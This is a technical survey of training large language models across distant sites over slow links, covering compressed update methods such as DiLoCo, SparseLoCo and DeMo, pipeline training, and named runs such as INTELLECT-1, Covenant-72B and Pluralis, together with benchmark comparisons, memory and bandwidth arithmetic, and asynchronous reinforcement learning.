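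Douillard and colleagues tested the full streaming method by training a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 250 billion tokens. With two replicas and 25 billion tokens, it reached a loss of 2.66, compared with 2.67 for data parallelism, and exchanged 1.1 terabytes instead of 441, about 400 times less. They estimate that this run would take 53 minutes with their method over a link of 1 gigabit per second, and 109 hours with data parallelism. The method did somewhat worse with four replicas, at 2.73, but the gap to data parallelism shrank from 2.2% to 0.8% when they trained on ten times as much text.

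### Sending only the largest changes

Most entries of an outer gradient are small. Sparsification leaves many of them out, usually by sending only the k largest in each block of parameters (top-k). The share of entries that a site sends is called the density. Choosing entries at random is simpler but works much worse. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025), random selection at a density of 3% gave a loss of 2.98, compared with 2.70 for top-k.

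Simply discarding the rest would lose information, since a parameter that changes slowly but steadily might never make the cut. Error feedback prevents this by saving the unsent part and adding it to the next update. In SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues propose, each replica keeps a buffer e and does the following at every outer step:

1. It multiplies the old buffer by β = 0.95 and adds the new outer gradient Δ, so e becomes βe + Δ.
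2. It sends the largest entries of e, rounded to two bits each.
3. It subtracts what it sent from e and keeps the remainder.

Suppose a site can send only one of two numbers per round, and ignore the rounding. The first parameter changes by 0.10 every round and the second by 0.03. The site sends the first number in rounds one to three, while the unsent second number grows from 0.030 to 0.059 to 0.086. In the fourth round the second number reaches 0.111, which is larger than the first, so the site sends it instead. The second parameter's changes still arrive, but late and slightly reduced.

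Researchers disagree about whether sparsification damages DiLoCo. Douillard and colleagues got clearly worse models when they applied top-k to their outer gradients than when they used 4-bit values. Sarfi and colleagues also got poor results when they added top-k to standard DiLoCo, even with error feedback. They suspect that the outer momentum keeps moving the model in the direction of the few large entries the sites have sent, until these dominate the training.

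SparseLoCo removes the outer momentum and uses the error buffer in its place. Both are fading sums of past outer gradients, and the average of the replicas' separate momenta is mathematically the same as one shared momentum. In the paper's tests, DiLoCo had a loss of 2.760 with shared momentum, 2.868 with none, and 2.761 when each replica kept its own momentum and repeatedly deleted the largest quarter of the entries. Replicas can therefore keep separate momenta and remove the largest entries with almost no increase in loss. The same removal happens in SparseLoCo's buffer when a replica sends its largest entries.

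DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), a related method, differs in that the replicas communicate at every training step. Each replica in *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) keeps its own momentum and cuts it into blocks of 64 × 64 values. A discrete cosine transform, also used to compress images, expresses each block as a combination of wave patterns, each weighted by a coefficient. The replica sends the largest coefficients and subtracts them from its momentum. The momentum therefore doubles as the error buffer, so no extra memory is needed. Without the subtraction, the replicas would keep sending much the same coefficients.

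For a model with about 1 billion parameters, Peng and colleagues report that DeMo sent 55 megabytes per step, compared with 2,417 for data parallelism, and scored two to four points higher on all three benchmarks. Sarfi and colleagues found that DeMo did clearly worse than data parallelism. The disagreement remains open because each team was testing its own method against others, and Peng and colleagues trained on ten times as much text. The table shows the comparison by Sarfi and colleagues, for a model of 512 million parameters, eight replicas and 10 billion tokens. Each total is the message size times the number of exchanges.

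| Method | Density | Exchanges | Size of each | Total per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 100% | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

At a density of 3%, SparseLoCo sent about 900 times less data than data parallelism, and its loss was only 0.4% higher. Two bits per value worked as well as 32, but one bit did not work and gave a loss of 4.79.

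This saving and the savings from synchronizing less often don't simply multiply, because the best density rises with the interval between exchanges. The table's SparseLoCo runs exchanged every 15 steps, an interval at which the best density was about 3%. The best density was 12.5% at 50 steps (25% did equally well), 25% at 100 and 50% at 250. Each of these works out to between 0.2% and 0.25% of the values per inner step, so synchronizing less often at the best density saved almost no traffic, and the loss rose from 2.70 at 15 steps to 2.82 at 100. The best density probably rises because a longer stretch of training changes more parameters in ways that matter. An operator can still reduce traffic by choosing a lower density and accepting a worse model.

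Compression also doesn't remove the penalty for adding replicas. With 50 steps between exchanges, the best SparseLoCo setting had a loss of 2.78 with eight replicas and 2.88 with 32. DiLoCo had a loss of 2.93 with 32 replicas, and data parallelism had a loss of 2.69. The differences were smaller at 2 billion parameters and 16 replicas, where the loss was 2.36 for SparseLoCo, 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data parallelism.

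### One exchange of a 10-billion-parameter model

A sparse message has to include the position of each value, which can take more space than the value itself. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, with each site sending 64 of every 4,096 values. Each value takes two bits, and its position takes 12, since 2^12 = 4,096. Sending 14 bits for one parameter in 64 averages about 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than 32 bits.

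For a model with 10 billion parameters, one update has these sizes and takes this long to send:

| What the site sends | Gigabits | At 100 Mbps | At 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value, 32 bits | 320 | 53 min | 5 min 20 s |
| Every value, 8 bits | 80 | 13 min 20 s | 1 min 20 s |
| Every value, 4 bits | 40 | 6 min 40 s | 40 s |
| 1 value in 64, 32 bits | 6.9 | 69 s | 7 s |
| 1 value in 64, 8 bits | 3.1 | 31 s | 3 s |
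| 1 value in 64, 4 bits | 2.5 | 25 s | 2.5 s |
| 1 value in 64, 2 bits | 2.2 | 22 s | 2.2 s |

Once the updates are sparse, cutting each value from eight bits to two saves less than a third of the message, because the values' positions take up most of it. Sarfi and colleagues encode each position in 5.6 to 8.9 bits, depending on the density. Epoch AI calculates that switching from 8-bit to 4-bit values and sending only a quarter of them would allow a model eight times larger over the same links. But at that density, even ideal encoding needs about 3.2 bits per position, so the message shrinks only about 4.4 times.

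The table covers only uploads. Sites can add up dense updates as they pass them along, so each site sends and receives at most about two updates' worth of data, no matter how many sites take part. Sparse updates from different sites contain different positions, and in Covenant-72B every site downloaded all the other sites' selected updates from a storage service. With 20 sites and the 10-billion-parameter model, a site would download 19 updates of 2.2 gigabits each, about as much as one dense 4-bit update. With 1,000 sites, the download would take 36 minutes even at 1 gigabit per second. A central server could merge the updates first, but then the run would depend on that server.

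Measurements from the real internet are harder to interpret. Sarfi and colleagues report that exchanges for a 70-billion-parameter model with 20 replicas averaged 70 seconds on a machine that never exceeded 110 megabits per second uploading and 500 downloading. At those speeds, uploading one update in Covenant-72B's format would take 139 seconds, and downloading the other 19 would take nearly ten minutes. Perhaps the test used smaller messages, or the speeds are in megabytes per second.

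In Google's simulation of eight large data centers, reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), training needs a bandwidth of 198 gigabits per second with data parallelism and 0.84 with Decoupled DiLoCo, which is 236 times less. A link of 198 gigabits per second could carry the uncompressed update from the table in 1.6 seconds. At 0.84, the same update would take over six minutes, and the dense 4-bit version 48 seconds. Google's figures depend on the size of the model and the length of a training step, which the announcement doesn't specify. But as in the other results, the required speed falls from that of a dedicated fiber network to that of an ordinary business connection.

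### The memory each site needs

Epoch AI calculates that a household with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second could synchronize a model of about 600 million parameters in ten minutes by exchanging 32-bit gradients. In Covenant-72B's format, it could upload an update for a 165-billion-parameter model in the same time, but it would need a much faster connection to download everyone else's updates. It could not train a model of that size, because doing so takes about 2 terabytes of fast memory.

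A DiLoCo replica trains for many steps without contacting the others, and it needs every layer of the model to compute a gradient, so each site must hold the whole model. Compressing the updates doesn't change this. For each parameter, the site stores the parameter itself and AdamW's two running averages. At four bytes per number, these take 12 bytes per parameter, before counting gradients and intermediate results.

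DiLoCo adds a copy of the last synchronized parameters and the outer momentum, bringing the total to 20 bytes. A site needs these extra numbers only when it synchronizes, so it can keep them in ordinary computer memory the rest of the time. With fragments, Douillard and colleagues put the extra chip memory at 2% for a model with 100 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues kept the error buffer off the chips during training and swapped it in for AdamW's averages during the exchange.

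The table shows the smallest number of H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, that can hold the 12 bytes per parameter:

| Parameters | Memory | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 GB | 1 |
| 10 billion | 120 GB | 2 |
| 72 billion | 864 GB | 11 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 8,052 GB | 101 |

These are rough minimums. Gradients and intermediate results add to them, while storing some numbers in 16 bits would reduce them. Each Covenant-72B participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, which are newer Nvidia chips with more memory, and divided one replica among them.

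So DiLoCo can't train large models on home computers, but it doesn't require large data centers. A replica of DeepSeek-V3 would fit in 13 servers of eight H100s each. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used would fill about twenty such sites, and none of them would need the fast network or the power supply of a large facility. But the model has to fit at every site, so training a larger model requires larger sites as well as more total computing power.

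### Splitting the layers between sites

With pipeline parallelism, each site holds only a few successive layers rather than the whole model. It sends the next site its activations, the numbers that represent each token at that point in the model, and corrections of the same size travel back. Pipeline parallelism can use much smaller machines than DiLoCo, but they have to communicate constantly.

The amount of data a site sends depends on the model's width, which is the number of activations per token. At a width of n, a site sends n numbers per token, while each layer performs a number of operations proportional to n². This relationship is called the "square-cube law" because, for a batch of n tokens, the site sends n² numbers and each layer performs a number of operations proportional to n³. According to Epoch AI, Ryabinin and colleagues used this law in their 2023 paper on SWARM, a method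 for decentralized pipeline parallelism, to argue that slow links hinder larger models less.

Covenant-72B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so it can serve as an example, even though its participants did not use a pipeline between sites:

- Sixteen H100s in a row could each hold five layers. That is about 4.5 billion parameters, or 54 gigabytes at 12 bytes each.
- Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so each chip performs 27 billion operations per token. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second, it processes about 14,800 tokens per second.
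- Each token has 8,192 activations of 16 bits, or 131,000 bits. The chip therefore needs about 1.9 gigabits per second in each direction.

Over a link of 100 megabits per second, the chip would be busy only 5% of the time.

Doubling the width while keeping five layers per machine would quadruple the work per token but only double the traffic, so a chip of the same speed would need half the bandwidth. But those five layers would take up four times as much memory and no longer fit on one H100. A machine with fixed memory must hold fewer layers as the model gets wider, which raises the bandwidth it needs. The square-cube law therefore helps volunteers with small machines much less than it helps people who can use larger machines for larger models.

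Pluralis Research, a startup that has trained models of about 8 billion parameters with pipelines over the internet, compresses the activations. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis's Protocol Models confine each layer's activations to a small subspace, which makes them up to 100 times smaller. If both sites know the directions that span the subspace, they only need to exchange coordinates along them. In the example above, the sites would send about 82 numbers per token instead of 8,192, which would take 19 megabits per second instead of 1.9 gigabits. A home connection could carry that. Because the method restricts the model itself as well as the messages, it may limit what the model can learn, and results at 8 billion parameters don't show whether that matters for much larger models.

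One pipeline of sixteen H100s would take more than two years to process the 1.1 trillion tokens that Covenant-72B used. Twenty such pipelines would take about six weeks, but machines that hold the same layers would then also have to synchronize. They could use DiLoCo or SparseLoCo, with each machine exchanging updates only for its own 4.5 billion parameters. Because every token must pass through all the layers, a pipeline stops if a machine fails and no other machine holds its layers. In DiLoCo, the other replicas can in principle carry on.

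### Placing experts at different sites

A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 contains separate experts, which can be placed on different machines so that no machine has to hold them all. Epoch AI mentions two projects that do this, learning@home (2020) and SPES (2025). The approach suits the largest models, which increasingly have many experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 5% of its parameters for any given token, but under DiLoCo every site would have to store and synchronize all 671 billion.

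If the experts are at different sites, however, activations may have to travel between sites at every layer that contains experts, much more often than in a pipeline with several layers per machine. This exchange was already slow inside DeepSeek's cluster. Placing experts at distant sites therefore seems practical only if tokens rarely leave their site or the messages are very small. SparseLoCo instead keeps all the experts at every site. In a small test with a 645-million-parameter model, it had a loss of 2.741, compared with 2.739 for data parallelism and 2.803 for DiLoCo.

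### DiLoCoX and the 107-billion-parameter test

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) claim in *DiLoCoX* the first successful decentralized training of a model with more than 100 billion parameters, over a network of 1 gigabit per second. Their method combines DiLoCo with pipeline parallelism. Each chip holds some of the layers and runs both the inner and the outer optimizer for them. The replicas compress each round's outer gradients by rounding to four bits and by low-rank approximation, then average them while training on the next batches. Low-rank approximation replaces a large table of numbers with the product of two thinner ones. At rank 2,048, for example, a table of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers shrinks by half.

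Qi and colleagues argue that DiLoCo and OpenDiLoCo limit a model to what fits in one chip's memory. That limit came from the software rather than the algorithm, since Streaming DiLoCo and Covenant-72B both split a replica among the chips at a site. DiLoCoX does the same in Qi and colleagues' example layout, which puts a complete pipeline inside each cluster. This layout lets a site use chips with less memory but doesn't reduce the total memory the site needs.

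Qi and colleagues tested DiLoCoX on 160 Nvidia A800 chips in 20 servers, limiting the traffic for data parallelism to 1 gigabit per second to imitate slow links. Ordinary data parallelism processed 10.4 tokens per second and DiLoCoX processed 3,728, or 357 times as many. The ratio is so large because ordinary data parallelism is extremely slow on such a network. DiLoCoX itself reached only about 5% of what 160 such chips could process at their rated speed.

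The runs lasted 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with roughly 100 million words. The paper doesn't give the batch size or the number of tokens. The final loss was 4.20 with DiLoCoX and 3.90 with data parallelism. Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it corresponds to a perplexity of about 67 instead of 49. DiLoCoX without compression reached a loss of 4.02, so compression accounts for over half of the gap. Removing it also reduced the speed by more than two thirds.

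Both losses are also far too high for a finished model of this size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 107-billion-parameter model would need 2.1 trillion tokens, which would take these chips 18 years at the measured speed. DiLoCoX is therefore best described as a test of speed and early learning on a throttled network, and it doesn't show that anyone has fully trained a model this large this way.

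## What has been trained across separate sites

DiLoCoX ran on a single throttled network, but other groups have trained models on machines that were far apart. Companies such as Google, which used its own data centers and network, have done the largest of these runs. Runs on servers that outsiders contributed have been at least 40 times smaller than Google's, and runs that include home computers are smaller still.

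The table lists the main runs. The FLOP figures assume six operations per parameter per token, except for Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI describes as similar in scale to a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machines | Links between sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google, 2023) | not public | not public | about 2 × 10^25 | Google data centers at several sites | Google's own network |
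| Test model (Google, 2026) | 12 billion | not public | not public | Google data centers in four US regions | 2–5 Gbps |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | 0.5–4 Gbps |
| Consilience (Nous Research, from 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion at last test | 2.9 × 10^23 | approved contributors' machines | internet |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 servers per round, with at least 8 B200s each | about 110 Mbps up, 500 Mbps down |
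| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis, 2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | home and rented machines | home and data-center internet |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Pluralis's own machines and 330 contributed ones | from about 80 Mbps |
| Pluralis-13B (Pluralis, 2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | home and rented machines | home and data-center internet |

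### Company campuses with private links

Google trained its first Gemini models, released in December 2023, at several sites at once, with several clusters at each site. Glenn Lockwood cites the Gemini paper and Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian for this in *multicluster training*, a page of his supercomputing notes. Google built the system from groups of 4,096 of its TPUv4 chips, with each group sharing an optical switch. OpenAI later trained GPT-4.5 at more than one location. Neither company has published the size of its run, though GPT-4.5's was presumably larger than Gemini's.

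The companies do this because single sites are running out of power and space. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) reported that the leading clusters had reached 100,000 chips that year and that companies were preparing clusters of more than 300,000 for 2025. They thought synchronous training at a single site was near its limit. Network suppliers now sell "scale-across" equipment for joining distant clusters. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* covers such equipment from Cisco and Marvell, along with the Virgo network, which Google introduced in 2026 to run a whole campus as one system. Microsoft is also building linked data centers of about a gigawatt each, according to Epoch AI.

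The links between such sites are far faster than an internet connection. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, announced that it had joined two clusters of Nvidia H200 chips 52 miles apart with a bandwidth of 111.2 terabits per second. At that speed, a full 32-bit gradient for DeepSeek-V3 would cross in about 0.2 seconds, while each update in DeepSeek's actual training run took about 20 seconds. Two sites with this connection could therefore train together by ordinary data parallelism, without needing DiLoCo. DriveNets tested the link by comparing racks at one site with racks split between the two, so its result is evidence about the network rather than about a finished model.

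### Google's run over ordinary links

Google has also trained across sites without links of this kind. In April 2026, Douillard announced that his team had used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Data centers can usually get that much bandwidth from existing internet connections.

The run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization, which is plausible from a rough calculation. A 32-bit gradient for 12 billion parameters is 384 gigabits, which takes between 77 seconds and just over three minutes to send at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. With data parallelism, the chips would wait that long after every step, and a step itself normally takes seconds.

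In the team's experiments, Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1% accuracy on benchmarks when trained with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% when trained with data parallelism. The team also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run, and the model was as good as one trained on a single type. This result matters to a company that wants to use older hardware at other sites.

The announcement doesn't give the number of tokens or chips. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run would have taken about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, around a thousandth of the compute used to train Gemini Ultra. The run is the best evidence so far that a company could join large data centers without dedicated fiber, but all the machines were in Google's own facilities and under its control. Nobody has publicly reported a run of Gemini's size over links this slow.

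### Servers from many contributors

INTELLECT-1 is the first model of its size that many parties trained together. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes 30 companies and individuals who sponsored the training by providing servers with eight H100s each, in five countries on three continents. The servers used DiLoCo and exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps instead of 32-bit gradients at every step, which cut traffic 400-fold.

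The servers trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took one to seven minutes, depending on which servers took part. (Lidin and colleagues put the average at 8.3 minutes with 14 servers.) The chips were computing 83% of the time when the servers were on several continents and 96% when all were in the United States.

A fast connection between servers could become slow for no apparent reason, and because the servers passed their updates around in a ring, the slowest link held up all of them. Jaghouar and colleagues ran a program that kept measuring the connections and rearranged the ring to avoid the slowest ones. Training also paused every few days when a new server joined, because the others waited 30 to 60 minutes for it to download the model.

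The training used no home computers. A server with eight H100s is data-center equipment of the kind cloud companies rent out, so the individual supporters almost certainly rented theirs. The same is true of Covenant-72B, which required at least eight B200s per participant. In both projects, "decentralized" describes who paid for the servers and where they were, not what kind of servers they were.

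Covenant-72B differs from INTELLECT-1 in that anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. Participants earn rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network, which gives them a reason to fake the work. The organizers deal with this through a scoring system called Gauntlet. As Lidin and colleagues describe it, a round goes like this:

1. Each participant trains for 30 inner steps on the text assigned to it and uploads its compressed update to a storage service run by the company Cloudflare.
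2. A program called the validator applies some of the updates to the model and measures how much each one lowers the loss on a small sample of text.
3. The validator repeats the test on text that the participant was not supposed to train on. If the update helps more there than on the assigned text, the participant has probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score.
4. The validator selects up to 20 updates. All participants download these, average them and apply the result.

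On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update each round and 16.9 of the updates counted, so almost a third went unused. Some of this surplus was intentional, because the organizers wanted spare participants to replace anyone who dropped out.

Lidin and colleagues report that at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. They call this a lower bound because they counted blockchain identifiers, which can pass from one participant to another. But one owner can hold several identifiers, so the number of independent parties could be below 70.

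Lidin and colleagues report 94.5% utilization for Covenant-72B, which is the share of time spent training when each round has 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. The chips may have run well below their rated speed during those 20 minutes, however. Each participant processed 11.8 million tokens per round (30 steps of 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens), which takes about a quarter of the rated speed of a server with eight B200s. INTELLECT-1's chips reached 36% to 41% of their rated speed. Perhaps the faster servers in Covenant-72B finished early and waited for the 20 minutes to end.

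At these rates, the whole run would take about 80 days. The organizers couldn't plan its length exactly because they didn't know how many participants would join. Fewer joined than they expected, so partway through they paused the learning rate's decay for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule.

Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, falls between these two projects in size. Nous Research, a startup, organized it on its Psyche network and admitted only approved contributors. Training a model this large takes hundreds of gigabytes of memory, which makes home machines very unlikely here too. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues still described the run as ongoing, and the version they tested was a checkpoint (a saved copy) from its first run, so it is safer not to count Consilience as a finished model.

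### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues tested all three models alongside others trained in ordinary clusters. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. Random guessing scores 25% on each of the three tests in the table.

| Model | Where trained | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
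| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | ordinary cluster | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Consilience checkpoint | internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| K2 Diamond (65B) | ordinary cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | ordinary cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |

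INTELLECT-1 scored below Meta's Llama 2 7B on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, though on four the gap was two points or less. Llama 2 7B was trained with 40% more compute. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is close to the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time trained with a similar amount of compute. INTELLECT-1 was therefore roughly as capable as expected for its compute, though it used over six times as many parameters as the Qwen model.

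Covenant-72B, the strongest result, matched two conventionally trained models of similar size on most tests and used a little over half the compute of Llama 2 70B. This doesn't show that training over the internet is more efficient, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Covenant AI had better data. The company finished training with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics, which can raise benchmark scores considerably. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled.

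They then fine-tuned the model into an assistant without using the network of contributors. The result beat the chat version of K2 on hard mathematics problems, 26.3% to 19.1%, but did clearly worse on school mathematics (63.9% against 79.0%) and difficult reasoning tasks (55.0% against 69.8%). Jack Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, his newsletter on AI research, considered it a fairly standard language model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026, which seems fair. Covenant-72B shows that about 20 servers on ordinary connections can produce a sound 72-billion-parameter model, which was much less certain after INTELLECT-1.

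The Consilience checkpoint did no better than guessing on MMLU and scored below INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, despite having about five times as much compute. The cause is hard to determine from one checkpoint. Nous Research trained it with DeMo, which Sarfi and colleagues had found to do worse than data parallelism. But the checkpoint also came from the middle of a run, and such checkpoints often score below the finished model. The training text was different too.

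### Training with home computers

Pluralis is the only one of these projects whose runs include machines that a household might own. Its system, called Agora, uses pipeline parallelism. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe its largest run, Pluralis-8B, which lasted 40 days. They divided the model into seven stages of about 1.2 billion parameters. Each machine held one stage, and several machines held copies of the same one. Training worked as follows:

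1. A program called a trainer, which holds no part of the model, takes a piece of text and chooses one machine for each stage. Faster machines get more work.
2. The trainer relays the compressed activations from each machine to the next, and then relays the corrections back.
3. When the machines of a stage have together processed 2,048 pieces of text, each one updates its parameters with the gradients it has collected itself.
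4. After every 20 updates, the machines of each stage average a small part of their parameters in the background.

A machine that disappeared didn't stop the run, since the trainer could send the next piece of text to another machine with the same stage. This was essential because machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, a combined total of about 32 a day. For most new machines, the copy of their stage was out of date by the time it finished downloading. They spent 400 updates catching up with the others' parameters and another 100 preparing their optimizer before their work counted.

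The loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run. Per unit of rated chip speed, the system processed 63% as many tokens as an ordinary server with eight H100s. That is impressive because connections between machines in different places can be as slow as 80 megabits per second, according to Pluralis.

The 330 contributed machines were mostly consumer GPUs, according to Avraham and colleagues. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists home GPUs, major cloud providers and small operators on rental marketplaces as the sources of computing for its runs, but doesn't give the share of each. Some of the consumer GPUs may therefore have been in small commercial facilities rather than homes.

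Contributors supplied only a small part of the computing, at least for some of the run. A snapshot of the public dashboard, taken when 61 machines were online, shows that Pluralis itself operated chips that provided 92% of the network's combined rated speed. The whole network was rated at about 29 H100s, and the contributors' share was equivalent to two or three.

The contributors may have supplied more later. The run's typical speed of 170,000 tokens per second implies a network of about 41 H100-equivalents, larger than in the snapshot. If Pluralis kept the same machines running and contributors accounted for all the growth, the contributors' share would have reached about 35%. Their machines would then have performed between 2 × 10^21 and 9 × 10^21 FLOP, at most 2% of Covenant-72B's total. This range is very rough, but it gives an idea of how little training has so far run on computers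 outside the organizers' control.

The run also depended on Pluralis in other ways. Only Pluralis machines averaged the parameters, because a contributor who left halfway through would have disrupted the exchange. A Pluralis service decided which machines could join and assigned them to stages, and Pluralis machines saved the checkpoints that newcomers downloaded. Avraham and colleagues say that the run was not decentralized. They also claim that no single party ever has the complete model, but Pluralis must have had it in this run, since it saved every stage.

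Pluralis wants to change this. It says one of its design goals is for training to continue at a lower speed if a government revokes contracts for cloud GPUs. Its next run, Pluralis-13B, in September 2026, tested a version in which machines pass results directly to one another instead of through central trainers. The model was trained on 62 billion tokens, fewer than five per parameter, so the run was a test of the software rather than an attempt to make a good model.

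### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models overall, such as xAI's Grok 4. These internet runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Their compute had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute for frontier training had recently grown about 5-fold a year.

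If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 every year. A 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years, since 4^5 = 1,024. Epoch AI's figure is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, internet training would catch up around 2031. Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade, and says internet runs would still be behind even at equal compute.

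Even this looks optimistic given the runs of 2026. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, is the largest finished internet run for which there are figures, but it is still within the range that Epoch AI gave in December. It used 8 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 about 15 months later, which is growth of about 5 times a year. Frontier training compute is growing at the same rate, and if both rates held, internet runs would never catch up.

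Two runs are a weak basis for a trend. Pluralis's runs grew much faster, by a factor of 16 in the eight months between Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-8B, though they started from a very low level. But growth of 20 times a year from Covenant-72B would have required a run of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP by September 2026, and Pluralis-8B and Pluralis-13B were both far smaller.

No compute estimate exists for the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can measure the present gap. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year from 6 × 10^26 FLOP (a thousand times the top of Epoch AI's range), it would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, over 4,000 times Covenant-72B's total. This extrapolation could easily be a few times too high or too low, but there is no sign that the gap has narrowed.

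A run's total size also depends on how long its organizers are willing to wait, so comparing speeds is useful too. Epoch AI estimated the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times less than that of a leading data center such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. Fairwater could perform about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers if its chips reached 30% of their rated speed.

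The figures in the Covenant-72B paper imply a much larger difference. On average, 16.9 participants each processed 11.8 million tokens every 21 minutes, which comes to about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second. That is one-thirteenth of Epoch AI's number and less than 1/4,000 of Fairwater's. Epoch AI's number is close to the rated 8-bit speed of 25 servers with eight B200s each, so it may be the network's theoretical speed rather than its actual speed. At Fairwater's estimated speed, training Covenant-72B would take less than half an hour.

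BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network that trained Covenant-72B intended to train a model with a trillion parameters. If the model used all its parameters for every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, training would require 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take more than 50 years at Covenant-72B's speed.

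A mixture-of-experts model would take far less computing. But at 12 bytes per parameter, each replica would still need 12 terabytes of memory, as much as 150 H100s have. Contributors would have to bring whole clusters instead of single servers, or the organizers would have to split the model between sites, as Pluralis does.

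## Reinforcement learning across separate sites

The large runs described so far were pre-training runs. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant machines because most of the machines, called workers, only generate answers (rollouts) and return them with scores. Workers need updated model parameters, or weights, from time to time, but they don't need to exchange data with each other. The chips that compute gradients, together called the trainer, can stay at one site with a fast network.

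### What the workers do

Many reasoning models learn through GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several answers to the same problem and a program scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and score 1, and the other two score 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. The trainer then makes the right answers more likely. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

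A worker can produce such a group on its own, with much less memory than training requires. Running a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on one H100. Training it takes at least 384 gigabytes, or five H100s. A home computer would still need several graphics cards to run a model this size.

Adding workers also doesn't lower the model's quality, as averaging more replicas does in DiLoCo, because the workers don't change the model. But once the workers fill each batch of answers before the trainer is ready for it, adding more helps only if the developer makes the batches larger or the problems harder.

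### The asynchronous loop

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the trainer waits for answers and the workers then wait for new weights. Over slow links, both would be idle much of the time. Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the workers continue with an old copy of the model. Prime Intellect used it in 2025 for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe the loop:

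1. The trainer updates the model and sends the new weights in pieces to a group of relay servers.
2. Each worker downloads the pieces, reassembles them and checks that the copy is intact.
3. The worker asks a central counter which training step still lacks answers. A fixed formula chooses its problems, so that it can't pick easy ones.
4. The worker writes and scores its answers, then uploads them with a compact record of the model's internal calculations.
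5. A validator runs some of the answers through the model again to check that the worker used the right weights. This is up to 100 times faster than writing them, because the validator can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.
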